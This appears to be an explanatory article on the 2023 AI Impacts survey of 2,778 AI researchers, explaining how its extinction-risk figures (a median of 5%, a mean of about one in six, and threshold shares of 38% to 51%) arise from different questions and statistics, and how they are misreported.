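# Extinction Figures from the 2023 Survey of AI Researchers: The Questions Asked and the Numbers Reported

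## The survey and the statistics used to report it

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading venues for research on artificial intelligence (AI), asking, among many other things, how likely they thought AI was to lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. A writer can correctly report the answers as a 5% risk, a one-in-six risk, or up to half of researchers seeing a serious chance of catastrophe. The 5% in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* matches the median answer to most of the questions. One in six is roughly the average answer to one question, 16.2%. VentureBeat reported the share of people who saw a greater than 10% chance, which it gave as "roughly half of all respondents". The figures differ so much mainly because most respondents gave low probabilities while a minority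 gave very high ones.

### Who ran the survey and who answered it

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. The group is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and counts itself part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good and gives high priority to risks to humanity's survival. Grace led the 2023 survey with co-authors at the universities of Bonn and Oxford, among others, and the team registered its analysis plan in advance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reported the results as a preprint in January 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

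AI Impacts and its collaborators had run very similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and the team kept nearly all of its questions for 2023 to compare results across years.

The team aimed to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Five are conferences, where most machine-learning research appears. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading conferences on machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics. The sixth is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). A single paper was enough to qualify for an invitation, and the median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI. Respondents know the technology from their own work, but few have special training in forecasting.

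The team collected about 21,800 names from the published papers and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 that worked. The survey received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, but 95% of them finished the survey. The total excludes another 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing.

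Respondents got $50 each, or a donation to charity if they preferred. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the small experiment that led to this decision. The team put the addresses in random order, then offered payment to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the people it had first asked to answer for free. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes. Payment was meant to attract researchers with no particular interest in the subject, who might otherwise have left the survey to colleagues with strong views.

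With a response rate of 15%, most of the invited researchers never answered, and the results are skewed if their views differ from those of the people who did. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was nearer 10%. A rate of 15% is unremarkable by that standard, but the sample could still be skewed, so the team also took precautions and made checks.

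The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that opinions on risk would not affect who took part. But it included some of the authors' names and links to earlier surveys, so recipients could have worked out more. Afterwards the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. Seniority made little difference to how people judged the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either group.

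The most telling check uses respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey to push a view about it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, their median answer on extinction was 5%, the same as the whole group's. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence that they did not raise the average or the share of people giving 10% or more, since a modest surplus of very worried respondents could raise both without shifting the median.

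### Why different people got different questions

Most of the survey's results rest on far fewer than 2,778 answers because AI Impacts sent most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents, chosen at random. The smaller numbers are not due to respondents skipping the questions on extinction. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding the demographic, free-response and follow-up questions.

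Each respondent answered only some of the questions, partly because the survey covered too many topics for anyone to finish in 15 minutes. For instance, the team wanted forecasts of when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and each respondent gave forecasts for four of them.

The other reason is that answers to a complicated question can depend on its wording, which survey researchers call a framing effect. Showing one person two versions of a question is a poor way to detect this effect, because the first answer is likely to influence the second. If researchers randomly assign people to groups and give each group a different version, the groups should hold similar opinions to begin with, so a clear gap between their answers suggests that the wording caused it.

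All respondents were asked the overall-impact question, which had them divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of very advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each was then meant to get one of three questions directly about extinction or comparable disempowerment. The overall-impact question received 2,704 answers. The three extinction questions received 1,321, 661 and 655, together covering 95% of all respondents. The claim that "only 655 people" answered a question about extinction is therefore wrong, because 655 is the count for only one of the three questions.

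Splitting the respondents into three groups makes each group's average somewhat less precise. The standard error measures the typical distance between the average of a random sample and the average of the population it was drawn from. It equals the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread, divided by the square root of the number of answers. For the smallest group, Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation of 22.2 percentage points across 655 answers, so the standard error is about 0.9 points. Chance in who was selected might plausibly move that group's average by a point or two, but it cannot account for the difference between 5% and one in six.

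The survey defines the "very advanced AI" in the overall-impact question as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

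The definition of HLMI covers a wide range of tasks but doesn't require that machines be widely used to do them. A system that outperformed every mathematician and programmer would fall short of HLMI if no machine could also wire a house at a competitive price. HLMI could exist while most people still had jobs, because employers might be slow to use it. For the overall-impact question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Their probabilities are therefore conditional on that assumption, and a researcher who doubted that HLMI would ever arrive could still put 5% on an extremely bad outcome if it did.

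### Median, mean and threshold share

Suppose ten researchers each state the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and their answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 67%. These answers are invented to resemble the survey's real results.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth. Both are 5% here, so the median is 5%. At least half of the group answered 5% or less, and at least half answered 5% or more. The median does not imply that people agreed on 5%, since only two of the ten gave that answer, and it does not show how far the other answers are from 5%.

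The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. These ten add up to 160, so the mean is 16%. The two highest answers account for 117 of the 160, and seven of the ten people gave a figure below the mean. If the most pessimistic person had answered 100% instead of 67%, the mean would have risen to 19.3%, but the median would have stayed at 5%.

A threshold share is the percentage of respondents whose answer was at or above a stated probability. Six of the ten gave at least 5%, so the share at that threshold is 60%. Four gave at least 10%, a share of 40%. The person reporting the figure chooses the threshold, which greatly affects the result. The same ten answers yield 80% at a threshold of 1% and 20% at a threshold of 50%. The share also depends on whether answers equal to the threshold are counted. Four people gave *at least* 10%, but only three gave *more than* 10%. In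 a real survey, many respondents may give an answer exactly at the threshold because people like to answer in round numbers.

| Statistic | Value for the ten answers | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | A probability |
| Mean | 16% | A probability |
| Share giving at least 5% | 60% | People |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | People |

The real answers are distributed in much the same way. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question, the only one of the three with neither a time limit nor a specified cause.

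The last column of the table matters most, because a percentage can be either a probability or a share of people. The 40% in the bottom row means four people out of ten. None of the ten thinks extinction is 40% likely, so a headline announcing a "40% chance of extinction" would present a share of people as a probability. The reverse mistake is to read the median of 5% as "5% of researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity". Of the ten people, one thinks extinction is more likely than not and another puts it at even odds, which the median doesn't show.

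"One in six" is especially easy to misread because it has no percent sign. When used to report the mean, it refers to a one-in-six chance. "One in six researchers" is a claim about how many people hold some view, which the mean cannot support.

A threshold share needs both kinds of percentage to make sense. For example, 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% probability. The shorter version, "40% of researchers think AI could end humanity", omits the probability, so readers can't tell whether the 40% think the event is likely or only remotely possible. Someone who answered 10% is counted in the 40% but thinks there is a 90% chance that it will not happen. AI Impacts kept both numbers in its own January 2024 summary, writing that "a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more".

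## Finding out which question a figure answers

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked four questions about extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer for the whole group was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. A median of 5% therefore doesn't identify the question it came from, and readers need to know the question to check a quoted figure.

### The four questions and their results

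The overall-impact question offered five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as its example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three in between were moderately good, neutral and "on balance bad". When a writer quotes an extinction figure from this question, it is the number respondents gave to the "extremely bad" outcome.

For the other three questions, respondents gave a single probability. The outcome is the same in all three, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and only a few words differ:

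- In the general extinction question the cause is "future AI advances", and there is no time limit.
- In the loss-of-control question the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
- The 100-year question has the same words as the general extinction question, plus "within the next 100 years".

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
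|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In the text of their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues gave only a range, 41.2% to 51.4%, for the last column of the three extinction questions. The journal version gives a share for each question. Both versions use "greater than 10%" in the text but "10% or higher" in the charts of the same results. The chart label is right, so the shares include everyone who answered 10%. If 51.4% of the loss-of-control group had answered more than 10%, the group's median would have been above 10%, but it was exactly 10%.

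Nearly every respondent answered two of these questions. The overall-impact question came early, on the third page, and was the only one people could not skip. Everyone who saw it answered it, so the 74 respondents with no answer had presumably left the survey before reaching it. The extinction questions came at the end. About half of the remaining respondents got the general extinction question, and about a quarter got each of the others.

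AI Impacts assigned the three extinction questions to respondents at random, so a clear gap between the answers must come from differences in the questions. Comparing the overall-impact question with an extinction question mostly means comparing the same people's answers to both.

Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the extinction question to learn which scenarios worry researchers, what researchers expect to happen, and how much the wording changes their answers. These aims conflict. When two versions produce different numbers, the cause could be a real opinion about the scenario or a reaction to the phrasing, and readers can't tell which from the numbers alone.

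### Recognising the question from the number

When an article leaves out the question, readers can often identify it from the number. Means are the easiest to match because each question has a different one: about one in six for the general extinction question, one in five for loss of control, one in seven for the 100-year question and one in eleven for overall impact. A range of 38% to 51% covers all four questions, while 41% to 51% covers only the three about extinction. If an article reports that 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance, or that one in ten gave at least 25%, the figure comes from the overall-impact question.

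A few figures match more than one result. A mean of 14% could be a rounded result from the 100-year question, but it is also the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes in the 2022 survey. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave those outcomes at least a 10% chance. In 2023, 48% of net optimists, people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. And 9% is both the mean for the overall-impact question and the median extinction answer among people who had thought a lot about the subject. Readers can usually tell which result is meant from the number of respondents, if the writer gives it.

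The wording around a number is a weaker clue, because writers paraphrase. Gizmodo, for example, reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the median for the question about control was 10%.

### Why loss of control drew higher answers

The general extinction question covers every way AI advances could cause the outcome. For example, an AI system might escape human control, or a terrorist group might use an obedient system to design a virus. The loss-of-control question covers only cases in which people cannot control the AI. The general question includes those cases, so they can't be more probable than the outcome as a whole. If respondents understood both questions literally, the answers about loss of control should have been equal or lower. They were higher, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2% and a median of 10% against 5%.

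The gap of 3.2 points between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation was 23 points among the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question and 26 among the 661 who answered the one about loss of control. Because these were separate groups, the standard error of the gap is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points. The gap is about 2.7 times that. If the two wordings produced the same average, a gap this large in either direction would turn up in fewer than one survey in a hundred.

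The 2022 survey had the same pattern. The mean was 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the general question, and the medians were again 10% and 5%. With only 162 and 149 answers, the 4.8-point gap between the means has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 2022 result is weak evidence by itself. But because both surveys found the same pattern, chance is a less likely explanation for the 2023 result.

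The medians, 5% for extinction in general and 10% when the question named loss of control, make the two groups' answers look more different than they were. Medians move in jumps when many of the answers are round numbers. About 340 of the 661 people in the loss-of-control group, just over half, answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. In the general extinction group, 47% answered 10% or more, so a difference of about four percentage points in that share was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

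One possible explanation for the higher answers is the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. "Future AI advances" is vague, and respondents may struggle to see how advances as such would end humanity. "Human inability to control" AI supplies a mechanism, which may make the outcome easier to picture and so seem more probable.

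Some respondents may also have read the question conditionally. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 25% chance of extinction if that happens. The probability of extinction through loss of control is then 40% of 25%, or 10%. But a respondent could take "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given, and would then answer 25%. Only a minority would need to read the question this way to produce the gap. If a fifth did, and gave answers 16 points higher as a result, the mean would rise by 3.2 points.

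A smaller difference in wording could also matter. The general question is about AI "advances", which might suggest the next few years of progress, while the loss-of-control question is about "advanced AI systems", which sound much more powerful. A respondent who read the questions this way would not be thinking of loss of control as one part of the general risk.

AI Impacts tested its questions by asking people to say aloud what they thought the questions meant. This would probably have revealed a misreading that nearly everyone shared, but it could easily have missed one that affected only some respondents.

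### Why a 100-year limit changed so little

Extinction within 100 years is included in extinction at any time, so answers to the 100-year question should be no higher than answers to the general one. The median was 5% for both questions, while the mean was 16.2% for the general question and 14.4% for the 100-year one. The standard error of that 1.8-point difference is about 1.1 points, so chance alone could plausibly have produced it. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% is better evidence that the 100-year limit had some effect. It was 47% without the limit and 41% with it, a difference of about two and a half times its standard error.

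If the means are comparable, respondents placed almost nine-tenths of the total risk in the next century. That is inconsistent with a constant risk that continues forever. A risk of 14.4% per century would reach 27% over two centuries and 79% over ten, and would approach 100% with no time limit.

The answers make more sense if respondents thought the danger would come when very advanced AI arrives. In Grace and colleagues' combined forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, only 24 years after the survey, so a century would cover most of the dangerous period. But people who saw no time limit may have assumed one, such as a lifetime or a century, and others may have given 5% as a stock answer for "unlikely but possible" without considering the period. Any of these three explanations would lead to a small drop, so the survey can't distinguish between them.

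### Why "extremely bad" outcomes got lower answers than extinction

In the overall-impact question, human extinction is the survey's example of an "extremely bad" outcome, and other disasters could also qualify. Someone who puts 16% on extinction or comparable disempowerment should therefore put at least 16% on "extremely bad". Yet the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general extinction question.

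The 7.2-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The overall-impact mean is 9%, so its standard error is at most about 0.55 points, which it would reach if 9% of people answered 100% and everyone else answered 0%. The standard error for the general extinction question is about 0.63 points. The standard error of the gap can't exceed the sum of the two, about 1.2 points, so the gap is at least six times its standard error.

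Only the overall-impact question had respondents assume that HLMI would exist. If the danger comes from HLMI, this assumption should have raised their answers to it, which makes the gap harder to explain. The assumption could have lowered those answers only if respondents saw a large danger from weaker AI. Even if they were certain that HLMI would arrive, weaker AI would have to account for at least 7.2 of the 16.2 percentage points, or 44% of the risk.

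The layout may also explain the difference. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which had nearly the same questions, the overall-impact page has five boxes that each start at 0, with a running total underneath. The extinction questions have a single percentage box. With five boxes, respondents see the good and neutral outcomes alongside the bad ones and must take points from them to give more to "extremely bad". They can also leave a box at 0 without any effort. With a single box, nothing on the page prompts them to consider other outcomes.

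Some respondents may also not have counted disempowerment as "extremely bad", since that label mentions only extinction. A researcher who imagined people living comfortably under the permanent rule of machines might have called that "on balance bad". AI Impacts reports a mean of 18% for "on balance bad", which is large enough to allow this explanation, since moving 7.2 points from there to "extremely bad" would close the gap. However, the extinction questions specify disempowerment that is as permanent and severe as extinction, and few people who read them carefully would call that merely bad on balance.

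Neither explanation fits the 2022 results well. The five boxes and their labels were the same then, but the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, close to the 15.7% for the general extinction question. The 2022 sample was small enough to hide a real gap of a few points. Still, the "extremely bad" mean fell by five points between the two surveys while the general extinction mean barely moved, and a change in who took the survey should have affected both.

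In 2023, AI Impacts changed the order of the questions and added a set about 11 worrying scenarios, including deepfakes and worsening inequality. It says half of the respondents saw these before any mention of extinction. Thinking about serious but survivable harms could have led people to assign more probability to "on balance bad" and less to "extremely bad". This is a guess, but anyone could test it with the public, anonymised answers by comparing the overall-impact answers of people who saw the scenarios with those of people who did not.

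Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as "mostly consistent" and note that they are close to the overall-impact answers. They suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined may therefore have involved extinction or similar disempowerment. Both medians are 5%, which fits that reading, but the means do not fit it. Equal medians are also weak evidence that people had the same outcomes in mind, because a person can give 5% to two different events.

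### Does the median researcher put the risk at 5% or more?

AI Impacts concludes from the three extinction questions that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or a similar outcome from AI. It argues that anyone who gives 5% to extinction within 100 years, or to extinction through loss of control, must give at least 5% to extinction from AI at any time and by any route. At least half of the respondents to each question answered 5% or more, so at least half of all respondents should put the general risk at 5% or more.

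The argument assumes that people's answers are coherent, meaning that nobody gives a higher probability to part of an event than to the whole. The loss-of-control results show that this assumption is unsafe. The median for loss of control was 10%, so by the same reasoning the median for the general risk should be at least 10%. But when AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents the general question, their median was 5%. Some people who gave 5% to loss of control might likewise have given less than 5% to the general risk.

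Other parts of the survey also show signs of incoherence. In respondents' combined forecasts, the chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks reaches 50% in 2047, but the chance of full automation of all occupations doesn't reach 50% until 2116, although occupations consist largely of tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that the answers about what AI systems will be like in 2043 were "not even close to a consistent set of probability distributions".

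The conclusion about 5% still holds because it doesn't depend on the combined argument. The 1,321 people who got the general extinction question are a random sample of the respondents, and their median was 5%. This result doesn't depend on assumptions about how they would have answered a different question. The 655 people who got the 100-year question add some support, since their answers differed from the general group's in the direction that logic requires. The two groups total 1,976 people, and leaving out the loss-of-control group weakens the argument only slightly.

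The result also doesn't depend on a handful of people near the middle. AI Impacts reports that when it pools the three extinction questions, even the 45th percentile is 5%. At least 55% of respondents therefore answered 5% or more, with a standard error of only about one percentage point.

AI Impacts also treats the 5% median on the overall-impact question as a check. It is a weaker check than a separate survey would be, because the same people answered both questions within about 15 minutes, and someone who had put 5% on "extremely bad" outcomes may have repeated the number on the extinction question.

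## Choosing between the median, the mean and the share of respondents

On the general extinction question, the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. These statistics suit different purposes, and each leaves out something a reader might assume it includes.

### The median

The median is the best single figure for the view of a typical researcher. A few extreme answers can't move it far, which is useful in a quick online survey. On a question about what drives AI progress, Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood it. If one person in 50 made a similar mistake on the general extinction question and typed 100% instead of 5%, the mean would be 1.9 points too high, while the median would almost certainly still be 5%.

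The median's insensitivity to extreme answers is also its main drawback. It would be 5% whether everyone who answered above 5% had said 6% or 100%. Two questions can therefore have the same median even though the answers differ a lot, as the overall-impact and general extinction questions did. On overall impact, about one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 25% or more. On the general extinction question, at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. The 19% figure follows from the interquartile range, which is the distance between the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list. The range was 19 points, and since the lower answer can't be below 0%, the upper one can't be below 19%.

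Many of the answers are round numbers, so the medians tend to be round too. Grace and colleagues list the median probability of each of the five overall-impact outcomes for seven groups of respondents, such as people in industry and people who studied in Asia. Of these 35 medians, 32 are multiples of five, and all seven medians for "extremely bad" outcomes are 5%.

Identical medians are poor evidence that the seven groups agree, though they may well agree. On this question 57.8% of all respondents answered 5% or more and 38% answered 10% or more. About a fifth therefore gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably wrote 5%. When all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, this block runs from roughly the 42nd percentile to the 62nd. A group could be noticeably more or less worried than average and still have its median inside the block. A fairly large difference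 does move the median out of it. Among respondents who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48% gave 5% or more, so their median must have been below 5%.

### The mean

The mean is more than three times the median because most answers are low and a probability can't go below zero. The lowest possible answer is only 5 points below an answer of 5%, but the highest is 95 points above it, so a few high answers can raise the mean far more than low answers can reduce it.

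The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 16.2% mean comes from the most worried quarter of respondents. Suppose the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 20%, which fits the interquartile range. The lowest quarter might then average 0.5%, the next quarter 3% and the one above that 11%. The highest quarter would have to average about 50% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%, and it would account for nearly four-fifths of that mean. Those averages are guesses, but even if every answer in the lower three quarters were as high as the median and interquartile range allow, the highest quarter would still average 31% and supply almost half of the mean.

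More than half of the group answered below 10%, so the mean of 16.2% is not a typical opinion. The mean also doesn't show how much people disagree. It would be 16.2% if everyone had given that answer, or if 16.2% of them had been certain of extinction and the rest had ruled it out.

The mean is the right choice for someone who needs one probability to calculate with and has no reason to trust some respondents more than others. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster might multiply the cost of the disaster by its probability. Doing this with each respondent's probability and averaging the results gives the same number as using the mean. Using the median generally doesn't. If the government used the median, a quarter of researchers could raise their estimates from 20% to 80% without changing the budget.

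### The share above a threshold

A threshold share shows how widespread a given level of concern is. It is the natural statistic for an argument about whether worry over extinction is a fringe view, because that is a question about numbers of people. Its drawback is that the writer picks the threshold. The overall-impact question, with its median of 5% and mean of 9%, offers a wide choice:

| Chance given to "extremely bad" outcomes | Share of respondents |
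|---|---|
| More than 0% | At least 64% |
| At least 5% | 57.8% |
| At least 10% | 38% |
| At least 25% | About 10% |

The figure in the top row is a minimum because Grace and colleagues report only that 64% of respondents gave a chance above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Some other respondents may have given a chance above zero to extremely bad outcomes but not to extremely good ones.

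The median of 5% already implies that at least half of respondents answered 5% or more, so the 57.8% share adds little. It still helps readers who don't know what a median is, and it is useful for comparing groups whose medians are all 5%.

The share of respondents who answered 10% or more, between 38% and 51% depending on the question, adds more information. Few people would call a 10% chance of human extinction negligible, so this share gives a fair idea of how many researchers see a serious danger. But it doesn't measure how far above 10% their answers were, since an answer of 10% counts the same as one of 90%.

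The share of respondents who answered 25% or more is the figure to use for the size of the very worried minority, which neither the median nor the mean shows. It is also the figure most affected by bias in who took the survey. If researchers with such high estimates were twice as likely as others to take part, they would make up about 5% of the field, not the 10% seen among respondents. The same bias would reduce the shares at lower thresholds by a smaller proportion.

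### "At least 10%" and "more than 10%"

In the ten invented answers used earlier (0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 67%), counting the one person who answered exactly 10% raises the share from 30% to 40%. The text of the January 2024 paper mistakenly has "greater than 10%" instead of "10% or higher", which could make an even larger difference. On the general extinction question, the share who answered *more than* 10% could be anywhere from 25% to 47%, since at least a quarter of the group gave 19% or more. A journalist who copied that sentence could have overstated the share by as much as 22 points. Anyone who needs the exact figure can count it in the public data.

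The same slip probably affects another table in the paper, along with a second error. The table compares people by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Both versions of the paper give these shares for "greater than 10%":

| | Little thought | A lot of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |

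These shares can't be right if the medians that Grace and colleagues give for the same groups are correct. Among people who had thought a lot, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, so at most half of them can have answered above 10%, but the reported share is 71%. Their median for extremely good outcomes was 15%, so at least half must have answered above 10%, but the reported share is 41%. Swapping these two shares removes both contradictions, but a third remains. Among people who had thought little, 68% are reported to have given extremely good outcomes more than 10%, which is impossible if their median was exactly 10%. They can have given *at least* 10%, which suggests that the label is wrong here too.

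The overall share also suggests that the two numbers were swapped. Across all respondents, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. About 970 respondents belong to neither group, and the published figures would require only 3% of them to have given that answer. With the two numbers swapped, that share would be 37%, which is more plausible because it lies between the shares for the other two groups. It therefore seems very likely that 41% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. That difference is modest, whereas the published table makes the first group look twice as likely to be worried.

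### How the choice affects the trend

AI Impacts asked the overall-impact and general extinction questions in both 2022 and 2023. Whether researchers became less worried in between depends on the statistic and the question:

| Question | Statistic | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | Median | 5% | 5% |
| Overall impact | Mean | 14% | 9% |
| Overall impact | Share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
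| General extinction | Median | 5% | 5% |
| General extinction | Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |

The median can stay the same while the mean and the share of respondents fall, because it doesn't change when people above it lower their answers but stay at or above it. Suppose the four most worried people in the ten-person example lower their answers from 10, 20, 50 and 67% to 5, 10, 20 and 40%. The mean drops from 16% to 8.8% and the share giving at least 10% drops from 40% to 30%, but the median is still 5%.

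The fall on the overall-impact question is too large to be chance. The share fell by ten points, and the standard error of that change is about 2.3 points, based on 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The mean fell by at least three times its standard error. On the general extinction question, the rise of half a point could easily be chance, because only 149 people answered in 2022 and the standard error of the change is 1.9 points. The true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of three points to a rise of four, but a fall of five would be hard to reconcile with the data.

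On the overall-impact question, the mean for "extremely good" outcomes fell along with the mean for "extremely bad" ones, so respondents moved away from both extremes. Responses to the direct question about extinction show no decline, and it would therefore be misleading to summarize the results as "researchers became less worried about extinction".

A change in who answered could also have contributed. The 2022 survey went only to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey added four venues. Grace and colleagues say that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample. But their published comparison covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, not the chance of extremely bad outcomes. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. Those who finished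 in 2022 may have been unusually interested in the subject, though nobody has shown that this raised their estimates.

The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016. The median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, so medians on this question do move when enough people near the middle change their minds.

### "One in six" or 16%

A writer who reports the mean can give it as 16.2% or round it to "one in six" (16.7%). The two figures are close enough for most purposes, but people tend to perceive a risk as larger when it is written as "one in X".

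*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, by Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, describes seven experiments, all in Italy. In one, 63 maternity ward patients imagined a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria was 1 in 200 and others that it was 5 in 1,000, which is the same risk. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the probability at 3.8 on average and the second at 3.1. Average worry was 5.2 in the first group and 4.2 in the second, and both groups considered malaria about equally severe. Among 80 other adults who read about hepatitis A, the probability ratings were 3.9 and 2.9.

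The effect seems to come from the number 1 itself. Ratings hardly differed between 3 in 48 and 10 in 160, or between 2 in 5 and 40 in 100, although the denominators were just as unequal. Pighin and colleagues suggest that a single affected person may be easier to picture, or to imagine being, but they did not test this. Showing people a grid of icons, with the affected ones in a different colour, nearly removed the effect. On an 11-point scale, the ratings for 1 in 10 and 10 in 100 were 5.9 and 6.0 with the grid, and 7.4 and 5.6 without it.

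They also tried the malaria scenario on 56 doctors, whose average rating was 4.5 for both formats. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to +0.7, so a gap as large as the one among the patients was still just possible. The result therefore doesn't show that experts are unaffected by the format.

Later work confirmed the effect but found it smaller. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) combined 11 comparisons with 1,131 participants and estimated the difference at 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.54. A difference of that size means that a person who reads "1 in X" has about a 62% chance of giving a higher rating than a person who reads the equivalent ratio, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

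Most of these experiments compared "1 in X" with other ratios, but journalists usually choose between "one in six" and "16%". *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) made that comparison directly and found that perceived risk was about 30 points higher for "1 in x" than for the same number as a percentage. It was 11 points higher than the percentage for "x in 100" and 13 points higher for "x in 1000". Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed experiments on health information and rated the evidence for the "1 in x" effect as strong, although six of the 22 findings they weighed showed no effect.

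The higher impression also appears to be less accurate. In the five experiments in *1-in-X bias* (2018), which involved 975 adults, people who read "1 in X" overestimated the actual numbers by more than people who read an equivalent ratio. People with weaker numerical skills were no more prone to this bias than the rest. Sirota and Juanchich found in *Ratio format shapes health decisions* that the format also has small effects on people's decisions, which they argue still matter.

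All of this research concerns health risks or similar personal dangers, and none of it tests statements about experts' average beliefs. The size of the effect for "AI researchers see a one-in-six chance of extinction" is therefore unknown, but there is little reason to expect the opposite effect. An article that gives the mean as "one in six" and the median as "5%" makes a threefold difference look even larger. It could use the same format for both, either 16% and 5% or one in six and one in 20.

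### Whether to average the probabilities at all

Under one common scoring rule, the mean of a group's forecasts scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. The rule takes the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The forecasters' average score always equals the score of their mean plus the variance of their answers (the square of the standard deviation), and variance is never negative. This is the best reply to anyone who objects to the mean because the average of many guesses is still a guess.

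For the general extinction question, the standard deviation is 0.23, so the variance is about 0.053. If AI never causes extinction or comparable disempowerment, the mean of 16.2% has a squared error of 0.026, and the respondents' answers have an average squared error of 0.079. If it does, the figures are 0.702 and 0.755. Either way, adopting the mean gives a lower expected error than adopting the answer of a randomly chosen respondent.

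This result doesn't show that the mean is better than the median. A forecast of 5% would score 0.0025 if the catastrophe never happens and 0.9025 if it does, so it scores better than the mean only if the catastrophe never happens. The result also doesn't show that the mean is close to the truth. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other contexts, but averaging works when individual errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out. AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same public arguments. If these have led most of them to overestimate or underestimate the risk, surveying more of them won't remove the shared error.

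These forecasts also deserve more doubt than most. Experts in a subject often forecast it poorly, and the respondents' answers are so far apart that few of them can be near the truth. Nobody can check the respondents' record on human extinction, so we can't give the better forecasters more weight. Some respondents may also have given high answers without much thought. A person who writes 50% to mean "I have no idea" adds as much to the mean as ten people who thought carefully and wrote 5%.

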